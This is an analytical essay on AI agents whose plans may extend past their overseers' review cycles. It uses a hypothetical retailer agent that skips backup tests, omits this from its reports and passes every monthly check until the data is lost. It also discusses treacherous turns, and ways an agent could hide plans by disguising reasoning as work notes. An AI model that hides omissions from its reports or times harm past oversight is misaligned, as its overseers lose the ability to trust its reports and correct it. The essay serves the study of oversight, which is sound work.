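# When AI agents plan further ahead than their overseers check

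## An agent, an overseer and the time between checks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction in between. Its overseer is whoever checks the work and can reward, correct or stop the agent. This could be a manager, an institution, or another AI system that reads the logs. Overseers judge only by the results that have arrived by the time they check. Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent able to plan beyond that point might follow a course that looks good at every check and does harm later.

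Suppose a retailer has an agent run its ordering software for a year. The agent patches servers, fixes bugs and buys computing capacity. On the first of each month, the head of engineering reviews the figures for downtime, spending and faults repaired. In early March the agent stops testing whether the backups can be restored. The tests use computing time, and skipping them causes no immediate downtime, so the reports for March through October show a small saving and no loss of service. The figures in all eight reports are correct, and the agent passes every review. In early November a storage failure destroys the order database, and the backups turn out to be unreadable.

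The case does not establish why the agent stopped. It may have compared this week's costs and never considered a storage failure. It may have worked out that a failure would happen eventually, but ignored it because no review would count it. Or losing the database may have served some aim of its own. The damage is the same under each explanation, but the agent's abilities differ considerably, and so do the steps an overseer would need to take to prevent it.

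Researchers have built the same kind of delay into simulated businesses. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with a million dollars and no customers, and grades them on the cash left at the end. The agents cannot observe customer satisfaction directly, so a lapse in quality shows up later, when customers cancel and the company's reputation drops. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, in which an agent does the buying for a produce wholesaler for 90 days. Restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, and after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10 percent short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of those customers' volume.

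### Rewards, episodes and the discount factor

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds persistent objectives and planning over several steps, and notes that human oversight of such systems is increasingly "intermittent rather than continuous". Most current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software that passes the model's output to the tools and feeds the results back.

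Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives some information about its situation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the trainer adds up the rewards into one score. It is naturally one game for a chess program and one conversation for a chatbot.

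The span of time that training responds to may differ from what trainers call an episode. Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the two in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training could produce deceptive systems. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no adjustment to the model can reflect anything that happened more than six months after the action that caused it. Six months is therefore the upper limit, and the real span may be much shorter. It can also be longer than what trainers call an episode, if an action in one game or conversation affects the score in the next and the training method picks this up.

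Later rewards usually count for less. The trainer sets a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. The sum that training pushes upwards, the return, is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ close to zero the agent is short-sighted, in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and with γ close to one it gives future rewards more weight.

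As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is the sum of the weights on all rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …. For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so a reward of one at every step for ever has the same value as 100 such rewards without discounting. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026), a paper on engine control, uses the same figure. The weights decline gradually, and a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its undiscounted value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε at 1 percent, that is 459 steps.

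How far ahead an agent plans in time also depends on how long each step lasts. One hundred steps take about 17 minutes if the agent acts every ten seconds, and more than three months if it acts once a day. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's Dota team described a program that played a team video game. Each step took 0.133 seconds of game time and γ was 0.9993, which gave an effective horizon of about 180 seconds. A game could last for tens of thousands of steps, many times longer than that horizon. For the retailer's agent, acting every ten seconds, an effective horizon of one month would require a γ of about 0.999996. The engine-control paper points out that a higher γ makes learning harder, because a longer horizon includes more actions that could have led to each reward.

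*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the best policy depends on the discount factor γ. An agent stands at a fork. The right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². That is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The best policy takes this branch at middling values of γ. It avoids the branch at very low values, where the gain of 50 is too distant to matter much, and at very high values, where the loss nearly cancels the gain. Looking further ahead protects against the delayed loss here because the loss is part of the agent's own score.

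If the episode instead ended after the second reward, the −50 would never enter the score, and a higher γ would only make the branch look better. An agent trained on the retailer's monthly figures, in one-month episodes, would have been in this position, because nothing that happened in November could have lowered its score for March.

The discount factor is part of the training score, and the finished agent does not necessarily reason in the same way. Qi and colleagues note that the formal framework applies mainly to agents shaped by reinforcement learning, while others work from instructions alone. Even for agents shaped by reinforcement learning, Carlsmith stresses that training makes rewarded actions more likely but does not settle what aims, if any, form inside the model. An effective horizon of 100 steps is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the agent plans in use.

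### Windows, lags and horizons

"Horizon" has so far meant a number of steps, a weighting of rewards and a length of time, and it has other senses in writing on agents. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of some 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field conflates the length of a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and the persistence of information between sessions. Discussing delayed harm requires the following distinctions, illustrated with the retailer's agent.

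| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation window | The period whose results an overseer sees before passing judgement on the agent | One month |
| Detection lag | The time from a harmful act to the moment an overseer notices it | Eight months, from March to November |
| Task horizon | The length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that the agent completes with a stated chance of success | Two days at a 50 percent chance, say, on tests before purchase |
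| Planning horizon | How far into the future the agent works out the consequences of its actions when it chooses among them | Unknown: perhaps the next command, perhaps November |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the outcomes lie that the agent acts to bring about | Unknown: perhaps the next report, perhaps years |
| Run length | The clock time for which the agent works without a human stepping in | Up to a month |

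The evaluation window and the detection lag both concern the overseer, and either can be longer. If the agent had crashed the website, customers would have called within minutes, weeks before the next review. But the neglected backups went unnoticed through eight evaluation windows. Their neglect caused delayed harm, which is harm that appears only after the window in which the overseer judged its cause.

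How far ahead an agent plans can differ from how far ahead its goals extend, and a chess program is a clear example. It may search many moves ahead and give up a piece now for an advantage that arrives much later, so its planning horizon is long by the standards of the game. Its goal horizon is the end of the game, because its calculations give no value, positive or negative, to anything that happens afterwards.

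A patient saver is the reverse case. Someone who sets up a monthly pension transfer at 35 is aiming for an outcome thirty years away, but the plan has one step and doesn't require forecasting what markets or governments will do in any particular year. An agent could likewise have an aim far in the future while its working plan is little more than "keep this job".

Long tasks do not require long plans. An agent that moves a large body of code to a new programming language might work for a week by running the tests, repairing the first failure and running the tests again, without ever needing to think days ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) states that "step-by-step reasoning is not planning". A fixed buying rule that Bansal and colleagues wrote as a baseline for AI models also shows this. The rule uses the last 14 days of sales and the orders on the books to buy enough stock to cover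 those orders, the delivery time and a buffer of a day and a half. It keeps no notes. Over the 90-day quarters it earned $6,412 on average, more than 13 of the 16 models tested.

Textbooks classify agents by their planning horizon, which is how far ahead they plan. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes agents that ignore the future, agents that look a fixed number of stages ahead, agents that look ahead until some task is done, and agents that plan on going on for ever. A doctor who first orders a test and then chooses a treatment plans two stages. A dog that runs to its owner when called acts for a reward a few seconds away, but presumably wouldn't for one a few months away, whereas people work now for next year's holiday. This classification is harder to apply to a language model, whose plans may be partly in its written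 reasoning, partly in its notes to itself and partly in a form an overseer can't read. In SMB Bench, each simulated morning begins as a fresh conversation and only a notebook of limited size carries over, so the agent has to keep a plan for next month in the notebook or work it out again.

Task horizon and run length are the quantities people most often mistake for the planning horizon, perhaps because both are easy to express in hours. The research organisation METR, whose measurements made the task horizon well known, calculates it by timing human experts on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done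 a thousand times, since different people could work on them in parallel.

How long an agent runs depends as much on people as on the agent. Anthropic found in early 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Around the new year, only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. METR's estimate of task length for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in use at the time, was nearly five hours, measured by how long the work takes a person. Both figures can be right because an agent may do five hours of human work in ten minutes, and a user may step in long before the agent would have had to stop.

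### The argument in five premises

With these terms the worry can take the form of an argument:

1. Agents' horizons exceed their overseers' evaluation windows, or will come to exceed them.
2. Some courses of action look good within the window and do harm after it.
3. An agent could have reason to choose such a course.
4. It could carry the plan through in an uncertain world.
5. Overseers cannot make up the difference.

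If all five hold, an agent could pass every check on the way to an outcome that its overseers would have stopped had they seen it coming. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) raise a well-known version of this concern in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*. They argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build such agents beyond a certain level of capability.

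Each premise needs its own evidence, because evidence for one seldom supports another. Measurements of AI agents bear on the first and the fourth. The second is more about the world than about AI, and firms and investment funds have long experience of managers whose decisions look good this year and turn out badly later. The third depends on what training instils, and the fifth on what overseers can do besides wait.

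"Horizons" in the first premise is ambiguous. Comparing a two-day task horizon with a one-month evaluation window compares the difficulty of a piece of work with a length of calendar time. An agent with a two-day task horizon might still consider next year when it chooses, and an agent that can finish a month's work in a single run might consider nothing beyond its next command. To deliberately time harm to fall after a review, an agent needs a planning horizon that extends past the review. Its goal horizon must also extend past the review, unless the harm is only a by-product.

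That exception bears on the third premise, because an agent could choose a harmful course for two different reasons. It might have a distant goal and behave well in the meantime to stay in place. This is the pattern of the treacherous turn, in which an agent stops behaving well once defection would succeed. Or it might aim only at a good result in the next review and give no weight to the later damage its choice causes. The second kind of agent needs neither a distant goal nor a plan that reaches past the window, so the first premise hardly matters for the careless, delayed harm it does. The retailer could have lost its backups to either kind just as easily.

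The fourth premise is hardest to satisfy for the deliberate variety. A plan meant to succeed in November has to survive software updates, changes of staff, the agent's own mistakes and unforeseen events. *CEO-Bench* and SMB Bench test a similar skill, though for profit rather than harm. In SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of them, the agents linked the falling orders in writing to their own earlier shortfalls. In only 12 of those did they also extend protection against shortfalls to all six accounts within three days of writing this down. Noticing a delayed effect and acting on it in time are evidently separate abilities, and a long deception would require both.

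Overseers can estimate consequences instead of waiting for them, which counts against the fifth premise. SMB Bench gives a modest example. A buyer could save money in the last weeks of the quarter by letting deliveries run short, since customers would react only after the final day. The grading formula therefore deducts a reserve for the demand that will be lost over the following 28 days because of earlier shortfalls. Carlsmith describes the general possibility, imagining a supervisor who predicts well enough to reward or penalise an action before its results arrive. But the customers' reactions in SMB Bench were known in advance because their rules were written for the benchmark. To make a similar estimate, the retailer's head of engineering would first have had to think of the backups.

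## What task-horizon measurements say about how far ahead agents plan

METR's series of task horizons measures how hard a task an agent can complete, and an agent can complete hard tasks without planning far ahead. The first premise is that agents' horizons exceed their overseers' evaluation windows or soon will, and the series is the usual evidence for the agents' side of that comparison. It goes back to models from 2019 and is the longest record of growth in any of these horizons. The growth has been fast, and several attempts to explain it away have failed.

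### How METR arrives at a figure

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions.

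METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as quickly as they can, usually collects about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable timings, it relies on an expert's estimate. METR then gives an AI agent the same instructions, runs it six times on each task and records whether each run succeeds. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

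For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At p = 50 percent the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80 percent the left side is log 4, so the 80 percent horizon is 2^((α − log 4)/β).

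Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of roughly 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads its 80 percent horizon off METR's chart as four hours. Those two points imply that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The model would succeed on 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 67 percent of eight-hour tasks and 33 percent of 32-hour tasks. It would still succeed on 9 percent of tasks that take 160 hours, about a working month.

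That last figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. It also tried a curve on which success declines exponentially with human time, as it would if every minute's worth of work carried the same risk of a fatal error. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the exponential curve puts the 80 percent point at about five hours, close to the logistic figure. But it puts success on a 160-hour task at 0.1 percent, about a ninetieth of the logistic estimate. Results from tasks near the horizon barely distinguish the two curves, although the curves give very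 different chances of success for a long and complicated plan.

A 50 percent horizon mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, not an even chance of success on each attempt, so it is a poor guide to any particular task. METR tested a GPT-5 agent whose horizon it estimated at the time to be two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite, where 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if every run were independent. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler, closely specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, when their measured horizons were far shorter.

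### From minutes to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take them more than about four hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. The 50 percent horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

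METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. Counting only from 2023, it was 131 days, with an error range of 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Counting only from 2024, it was 89 days. Part of the change came from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent.

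| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | METR's error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
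| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows give METR's January estimates. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

The error ranges widen as models improve, because a good estimate needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure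 they trust it*, placed the model at about that limit.

METR responded to the problem with a harder test suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On November 20, 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

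### A working month and a working year

If the horizon is 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches T hours after 3.6 × log₂(T/16) months. It would reach a working month of 160 hours after 3.3 doublings, or 12 months, in May 2027. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after seven doublings, or 25 months, in June 2028. The same formula puts a 40-hour week at about the start of October 2026, which fits the reported result for GPT-6 Astra.

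The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in May had been a tenth of the estimate, both dates would be only 12 months later. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, agents would take 23 months to reach a horizon of one working month and 49 months, until the middle of 2030, to reach one working year.

A steady doubling time is an assumption. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post by Jonas Moss, fitted four growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models fitted past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR defends the exponential trend on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve. Neither point rules out a change of pace over the next seven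 doublings.

### Hard work and long foresight

Suppose the extrapolation is right and the retailer from the opening example has an agent with a task horizon of one working month, or 160 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, the agent would finish the month's work in 32 hours. If it started on a Monday morning, it could be done by Tuesday afternoon, and the head of engineering would have the finished work at the next monthly review. So a longer task horizon can put more completed work in front of an overseer at each check, but it doesn't by itself delay the consequences of that work until after the check.

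The task-horizon measurement also doesn't show that the agent looked a month ahead, or even 32 hours. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent doing this needs a good memory of past attempts, but it doesn't necessarily have to predict much about what comes next.

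Some long tasks reward foresight. An agent writing a compiler, for example, must decide early how to represent programs internally, and a poor choice will cause trouble in every later part. But the scoring program evaluates only the final product, so an agent that chose well at the outset receives the same score as one that chose badly, noticed the problem and rewrote everything in an hour. Fast repair can therefore substitute for planning, and METR's figures cannot distinguish between the two.

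The substitution works only while mistakes can be repaired. The retailer's agent could rewrite a faulty script repeatedly, but it could not restore a lost database. Similarly, an agent that tried and failed to deceive its overseer might not get a second attempt.

Rising task horizons are better evidence for the fourth premise, that an agent could carry a plan through in an uncertain world. METR's early agents often went wrong when they had to combine many steps they could manage separately. Agents that now complete tasks that would take a human a week must have become better at tracking a goal and recovering from errors. An agent would need both abilities to carry out a long plan, whether or not it devised the plan itself.

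### The statistical criticisms

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

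The correction matters mostly for models of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's trend. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn against extrapolating to tasks longer than those in the old suite, which went up to about 30 hours. They see no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with human time at the same rate. Tasks that take a person a working month might be barely harder than those that take a working week, or far harder, and the extrapolation would be wrong either way.

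The human timings are another weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the other 26. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in these times included, which widened the error ranges on the horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's timings were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

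None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10 percent. Even the factor of 2.3 would shift the dates for the working month and year by only about four months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make the hardest tasks look too short. This bias could alter the trend itself, and it can't be tested with the public data.

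The 80 percent horizons are less certain than the 50 percent ones. Moss argues that the 80 percent figures are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR hasn't conceded that much, but it says in a note on the measure's limitations (METR 2026) that the 80 percent figure is not fully independent of the 50 percent one. A curve with two parameters cannot fit the middle and both ends separately, so better performance on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon. This is a problem for anyone concerned with long deceptions, which would probably need far higher reliability than 50 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

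### Clean tests and work inside companies

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's tasks and to the people it timed, whom he calls a small and biased sample of METR's own peers. Drawing on METR's own paper, he says the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score every answer, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks punish a mistake. These are serious limitations for studying delayed harm, because an agent trying to get a harmful plan past its overseer would be dealing with another agent and might not recover from a single mistake.

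METR accepts much of this. It replies that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its first study, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people it times are new to the project and so are more like a new contractor than a colleague.

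OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

On METR's scale, these figures correspond to a 50 percent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and two hours and 20 minutes in October. This rough estimate treats the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draws a logistic curve through both points. The increase corresponds to a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes, though estimating it requires extending the curve well beyond the data. Agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones.

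Naam reaches a similar figure for the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI, 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Some of the gap arises because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports an estimate that experts in a particular field may work up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave the estimates three or four times too high.

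If that gap stayed constant, it would delay each milestone in the extrapolation by about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. Either way, the company data are evidence against any claim that today's agents can be relied on for a week's work in an ordinary workplace.

Success at OpenAI also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring a training run can take days, yet each decision may depend only on the latest readings.

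### Judgement without quick feedback

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

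A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score. Programs and proofs can be checked within seconds, so a model can practise on them millions of times, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

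A related METR experiment measured horizons in money. The "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed, and those METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5 percent faster. On larger budgets the agents fell behind people, even though the contest gives a clear numerical score. The results are from the summer of 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

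Planning past an evaluation window is a judgement task with slow feedback. An agent that wanted harm to appear in November would have to predict in March what the intervening reviews would examine, and it would learn whether it was right only when it was too late to correct the prediction. The two judgement tasks in METR's update are a small sample, and neither involves forecasting, but they suggest that the programming trend should not simply be extended to plans of this kind. The agents in SMB Bench, the simulated produce business, also handled slow feedback poorly, rarely linking a fall in orders to their own earlier short deliveries.

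### Plans that stay out of the written record

All the horizons so far come from models that can write out their reasoning before they act. A language model produces each small piece of text in a single pass through its network, and one pass can fit only a limited amount of calculation. Writing down intermediate results lets the model build on them in later passes and leaves a record that an overseer can read.

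In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured how much models can do without written reasoning. He gave them fairly easy mathematics problems, made them answer immediately and applied METR's method to the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes, and horizons measured this way were doubling around every nine months. On METR's software tasks, where it could write as much as it needed, the same model's horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes, about 90 times as long. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If both trends continued, the horizon without written reasoning would reach one hour around the beginning of 2029, by which time the horizon on METR's tasks would already have passed a working year.

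The shorter horizon may be what matters for a plan that has to stay hidden. To time a failure for after a review, the retailer's agent would need to work out what the head of engineering checks, which records would reveal the neglected backups and how long the old ones were likely to last. If it had to write those calculations down, someone reading its log might catch the plan months before the storage failed. Without writing them down, it would be limited to the equivalent of a few minutes' human thought at a time.

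This protection depends on the log accurately recording the agent's reasoning and on someone reading it. An agent might disguise its calculations as ordinary work notes, or divide them into pieces small enough to do without writing anything down. Developers might also build models that carry out long chains of reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. And some harmful plans need hardly any calculation. An agent could decide in much less than three and a half minutes to stop testing the backups and leave that out of its monthly report.

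## How long overseers take to notice

The first premise also depends on how quickly overseers notice harm, which depends less on how often they check than on when the harm shows up in something they check. The retailer's head of engineering missed the untested backups at eight monthly reviews. Employers had the same problem with people long before AI agents existed, and both management researchers and fraud investigators have estimated the delay.

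### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst, consulted for Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts with recurring disputes over pay differences. He wanted to measure how much responsibility a job carries. He noticed that managers and workers both thought of discretion as the absence of supervision, so he measured a job by how long a subordinate could do slightly substandard work before the manager would find out. He called this the time-span of discretion.

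Laner, Crossman and Baker tried the method for measuring a task's time-span for a prolonged period in factories around San Francisco, and describe it in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1969). An analyst asks the manager to list the subordinate's tasks, then narrows down the standard for each one. In an example from Jaques, a manager cannot say how many invoices a clerk should check in a day, but knows that five would be very slow and 50 very good. Further questions narrow the range to between 30 and 35. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day is just below standard. After two working weeks the clerk has finished about 285 invoices instead of at least 300, and the manager may begin to notice. The manager takes up to two more weeks to be sure enough to raise the matter, so the time-span for this task is about four working weeks.

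The manager might speak to the clerk every day during those four weeks, but Laner and colleagues do not count these conversations, because a manager can judge a subordinate's discretion only by its results. Managers often learn of poor results indirectly, when a customer complains or another department has to wait. Laner and colleagues also observe that slightly poor quality usually takes longer to notice than slightly slow work, and sometimes much longer. At the retailer, a drop in the number of faults repaired would have shown up in the next monthly figures, but the poor upkeep of the backups went unnoticed for eight months.

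Jaques claimed that time-spans lengthen at each level of an organisation. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) reproduces his scale, which runs from less than three months on the shop or office floor, through three months to a year for the head of a section, to 20 years at the top of a very large corporation. If Jaques is right, overseers are normally responsible for longer tasks than their subordinates, and a subordinate's mistakes show up while the overseer's own plans are still under way.

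An AI agent can upset this order. The retailer's agent went eight months without anyone noticing its neglect, which by Jaques's original test gave it the discretion of a section head. Yet its overseer reviewed it on monthly figures. Similarly, Worth and Brooks write that human managers who work one or more levels below their ability may do an excellent job, but over time they encroach on their boss's territory.

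The evidence for Jaques's scale is mixed. Laner and colleagues accept that time-spans rise with rank and that people whose jobs have similar time-spans tend to name similar pay as fair. The method did much worse for hourly-paid work, where equally competent analysts got different readings for the same jobs. Glacier's own workers refused to let it replace collective bargaining or the existing system of job evaluation.

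In 1964 Jaques simplified the method by replacing the moment of noticing with the date by which the subordinate was supposed to finish the task, and by rating each job by its longest task. This saved time but made the result depend on a single task. Jaques credited one plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all planning and development projects. Laner and colleagues found nothing longer than about 18 months in the daily running of a plant, so an analyst who overlooked the projects would rate the job 70 percent too low.

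The change also makes the later figures less useful for studying oversight, because a deadline does not show when anyone would notice bad work. Part of the rise with rank comes from how the measure is defined. Managers answer for the tasks they delegate as well as their own, so a manager's longest task can hardly be shorter than a subordinate's. Jaques's scale is therefore better evidence that senior people answer for long tasks than that they foresee more problems.

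Worth and Brooks tried the scale on US Army and Coast Guard commanders at three levels. It fitted in part, but the commanders' time-spans were shorter than it predicted because they were preparing for combat that might begin within hours or weeks. The two officers called their work a pilot study that could not substantiate a finding. Still, it suggests that pressure from above can make overseers of any rank look less far ahead.

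### Twelve months to discover a fraud

Jaques relied on managers' estimates of when they would notice, but fraud investigators can compare the date the misconduct began with the date somebody found it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys examiners every two years about occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

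| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33 percent | $40,000 |
| 7 to 12 months | 23 percent | $100,000 |
| 13 to 18 months | 9 percent | $150,000 |
| 19 to 24 months | 13 percent | $168,000 |
| 25 to 36 months | 9 percent | $250,000 |
| 37 to 48 months | 4 percent | $429,000 |
| 49 to 60 months | 4 percent | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5 percent | $1,115,000 |

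Dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its time range gives a rough monthly rate: about $13,000 for the shortest frauds, $8,000 for those lasting two to three years, and $15,000 for those lasting four to five. Median losses grow roughly in proportion to duration for the first few years and faster after that. The people who run the largest schemes may also be the best at hiding them, so this doesn't prove that individual frauds take money faster as they go on.

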